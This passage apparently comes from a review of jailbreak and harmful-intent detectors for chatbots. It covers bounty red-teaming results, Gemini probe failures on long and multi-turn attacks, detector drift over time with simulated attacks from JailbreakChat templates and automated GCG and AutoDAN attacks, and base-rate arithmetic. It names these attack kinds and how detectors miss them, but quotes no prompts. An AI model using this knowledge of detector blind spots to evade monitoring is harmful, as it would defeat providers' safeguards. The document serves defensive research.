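Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the last system in the table. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions in at least half the usual detail. No attack got answers to all eight. With only one serious vulnerability, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries. This range includes the oldest system's rate, so the ranking of the four systems by robustness is uncertain.

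These results show that a detector trained on synthetic data need not flag most real users. They are weaker evidence of whether it catches ordinary users' attacks, because the red-teamers worked for bounties of up to $35,000 and had fixed questions to answer. The training data also may not be purely synthetic. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe only on red-teamers whose exchanges had never been used in classifier training, which implies that other red-teamers' exchanges had been.

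The narrow subject also makes false alarms easier to avoid. Most people never ask a chatbot about anything close to chemical weapons, whereas a general jailbreak detector has to classify violent stories, insults and sexual content. Even Anthropic's second version raised more false alarms on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes of this kind still flag harmless expert discussions that contain alarming biological terms. It attributes this to training methods that let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. Its alternative method scores each exchange during training by averaging the scores of its eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. If one window scores 8 and the other seven score −1, the average is only 0.125, while eight windows that all score 3 average 3.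 On tests that included WildChat conversations as harmless examples, this method, combined with a penalty for uneven scores, raised the detection rate at 1% false positives by about 36% relative to earlier streaming probes.

### Long inputs and multiple turns in Google's probes

Google DeepMind has used probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how well several probe designs worked on inputs unlike their training data. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each design missed.

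| Detector | Short attacks | Attacks in very long inputs | Multi-turn attacks | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, then takes a weighted average over the whole input. Suppose one harmful token has a weight of 3,000 and every harmless token has a weight of 1. The harmful token's share of the total weight is 75% in an input of 1,000 tokens, but 0.3% in an input of 900,000 tokens, about the length of the longest inputs in the study.

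The windowed probe averages over windows of only ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute a harmful token's signal. In the example, the harmful token would supply 99.7% of its window's average. Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Taking the highest score can also cause more false alarms in long inputs. Four of the five designs that kept only the highest-scoring token flagged 7% to 82% of very long harmless inputs, while the windowed probe flagged 1.2%.

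The new design helped less with multi-turn attacks. The windowed probe still missed about a quarter of them, possibly in part because only 41 of the 3,175 main training examples were multi-turn attacks. Language models generated the multi-turn conversations used in both training and testing, so these misses do not measure a gap between synthetic and real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 20% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the windowed probe.

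Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of inputs to Gemini. Anthropic's latest system also uses two stages, and its probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier.

### How detectors age

A detection threshold that works for today's users may work less well a year later. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. All are single messages, so the results apply only indirectly to multi-turn attacks.

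About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site, which contained 76 usable templates, and simulated ten attacks a day. Half the simulated attackers were novices, who chose templates in proportion to total votes, and half were experienced, who chose in proportion to how fast a template was gaining votes.

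Suppose three jailbreak templates have 60, 30 and 10 votes and are gaining 0, 1 and 4 votes a day. A novice chooses in proportion to total votes, so picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. An experienced attacker chooses in proportion to daily gains, so picks them 0%, 20% and 80% of the time. If each group makes half the attacks, the third and newest template accounts for 45% of them.

About 900 more jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection from forums and prompt-sharing sites. Nearly all the templates from both sources had a blank for the harmful request, which Piet and colleagues filled with requests picked at random from other datasets. They took the harmless prompts from WildChat, where they also found 54 jailbreaks.

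Piet and colleagues describe the dataset as real user interactions, but that description mainly fits the WildChat prompts. People also wrote the jailbreak templates, but a program chose when each one appeared and which request it contained.

A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues then retrained it every week without new human labels. They used the current detector to label the week's prompts, then trained the next one on those labels as if they were correct. The table shows average detection rates.

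| Training | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

This works only if the detector starts out accurate and attacks change slowly. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month, weekly self-training reduced the detection rate at 1% false positives from 98.0% to 97.5%. Retraining every two months reduced it to 96.3%. If a detector mislabels a new kind of attack as harmless, the next detector is trained on those labels and learns to make the same mistake.

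Change in the dataset is likely to be gradual because its 3,000 attacks use only 76 templates, each appearing about 39 times on average. A detector that recognises a template once can learn to recognise its later uses. The self-trained detector did much worse on sudden changes, catching only 14% of successful attacks by GCG, an automated method that adds strings of odd characters to a prompt, and 10% of those by AutoDAN, another automated method.

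For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that tests what a prompt does. When a reply looks harmful, a language model separates the jailbreak from the request. The system then tries the jailbreak with ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, and raises an alarm if the replies contain at least five kinds. It caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN ones. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 1%. It is more useful for discovering new attacks than for blocking them, because it needs a harmful reply to start.

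Real data can therefore also go out of date, so the 2023 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat imperfectly represent chatbot conversations in 2026. The effect over nine months was small compared with the failures that followed a switch from generated to real conversations, but nobody can safely extrapolate it to three years or to multi-turn attacks.

### Performance at a usable threshold

Thresholds calibrated on human-written prompts can also fail. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, which employees of the software company Databricks wrote. They then tested the thresholds on user prompts from WildChat and another log, ToxicChat.

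The MTK detector flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of harmless prompts. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, which suggests that it matters more whether prompts come from actual users than whether people wrote them. The number of calibration prompts didn't cause the false alarms, because calibrating on the same number from ToxicChat produced fewer of them.

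Setting the threshold on real prompts reduced the false alarms. With that threshold, however, MTK caught only 0.2% of one family of attacks on Llama-3, even though it ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.918. This can happen if the attacks all score about the same. If each one scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts then catches none of the attacks, while one that flags 9% catches them all. On Llama-2, detection of the same family rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate increased from 5.4% to 7.6%.

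At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector that reads a model's internal states caught more than 42% of attacks on average across the 12 attack families in the study. The attacks were all published, single-prompt attacks, and none targeted the detector, so a determined attacker could evade detection more often.

Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the known attacks that MTK compares new prompts with. Replacing 200 of them with examples like those in the missed family raised detection of that family on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change reduced average detection of the other families from 47% to 10%. More examples of one attack can make a detector worse at finding others, and an average over all attacks may not show the decline.

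### How many flags are correct

If a share π of conversations are attacks, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Kulkarni's Qwen probe has a D of 55.3% and an F of 5.4% on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The table applies both rates, held constant, to 10,000 conversations. The last row uses the rate at which Mishra and colleagues found escalating attacks in WildChat, about three in 10,000.

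| Conversations that are attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21%, as in Kulkarni's test | 1,161 | 427 | 73% |
| 1% | 55 | 535 | 9% |
| 0.03% | 2 | 540 | 0.3% |

If 1% of conversations are attacks, a probe that caught every attack would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 16%. Lowering the probe's false positive rate to 0.56% would raise that share to 50%, even if it still missed 45% of attacks. This is why Google's researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they chose thresholds.

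### Privacy, labels and what providers do instead

The most accurate test of a detector would use a provider's own traffic, but Piet and colleagues ruled this out because of privacy restrictions. Providers also limit their own use of this traffic. For example, Sharma and colleagues got their harmless training examples from contractors instead of Claude.ai users. Google's researchers did use traffic, after removing personal information, and took the training and test examples from different products so that the detector would be tested on a different user population.

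A provider can also run a detector on live traffic without letting it block anything, which engineers call a shadow deployment. Anthropic did this with its latest system in December 2025. The share of traffic flagged, f, is

f = πD + (1 − π)F

so F can't be higher than f / (1 − π). Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of queries. If fewer than 1% were attacks, its false positive rate was at most 0.051%, and nobody had to read a conversation to establish that.

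The detection rate is much harder to measure because someone has to find the rare attacks the detector missed, so companies pay red-teamers to supply attacks instead.

Privacy does not keep researchers from reading public logs, but the labels are often poor. Piet and colleagues started with 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks in JailbreakHub and kept only about a third. Many of the rest were role-play stories or did not work with other requests. In WildChat, they read only the roughly 1,200 prompts that had produced a toxic reply from the language model Mistral, so any jailbreak that failed on Mistral stayed among the examples treated as harmless.

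Automatic labels for harmful replies can be just as unreliable. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 replies that a standard classifier had labelled harmful and found that only three gave information someone could act on.

Kulkarni suggests retraining a probe on a system's own traffic. This needs no GPUs once the system has stored the model's internal states, but people still have to read and label the conversations. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that training data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers.
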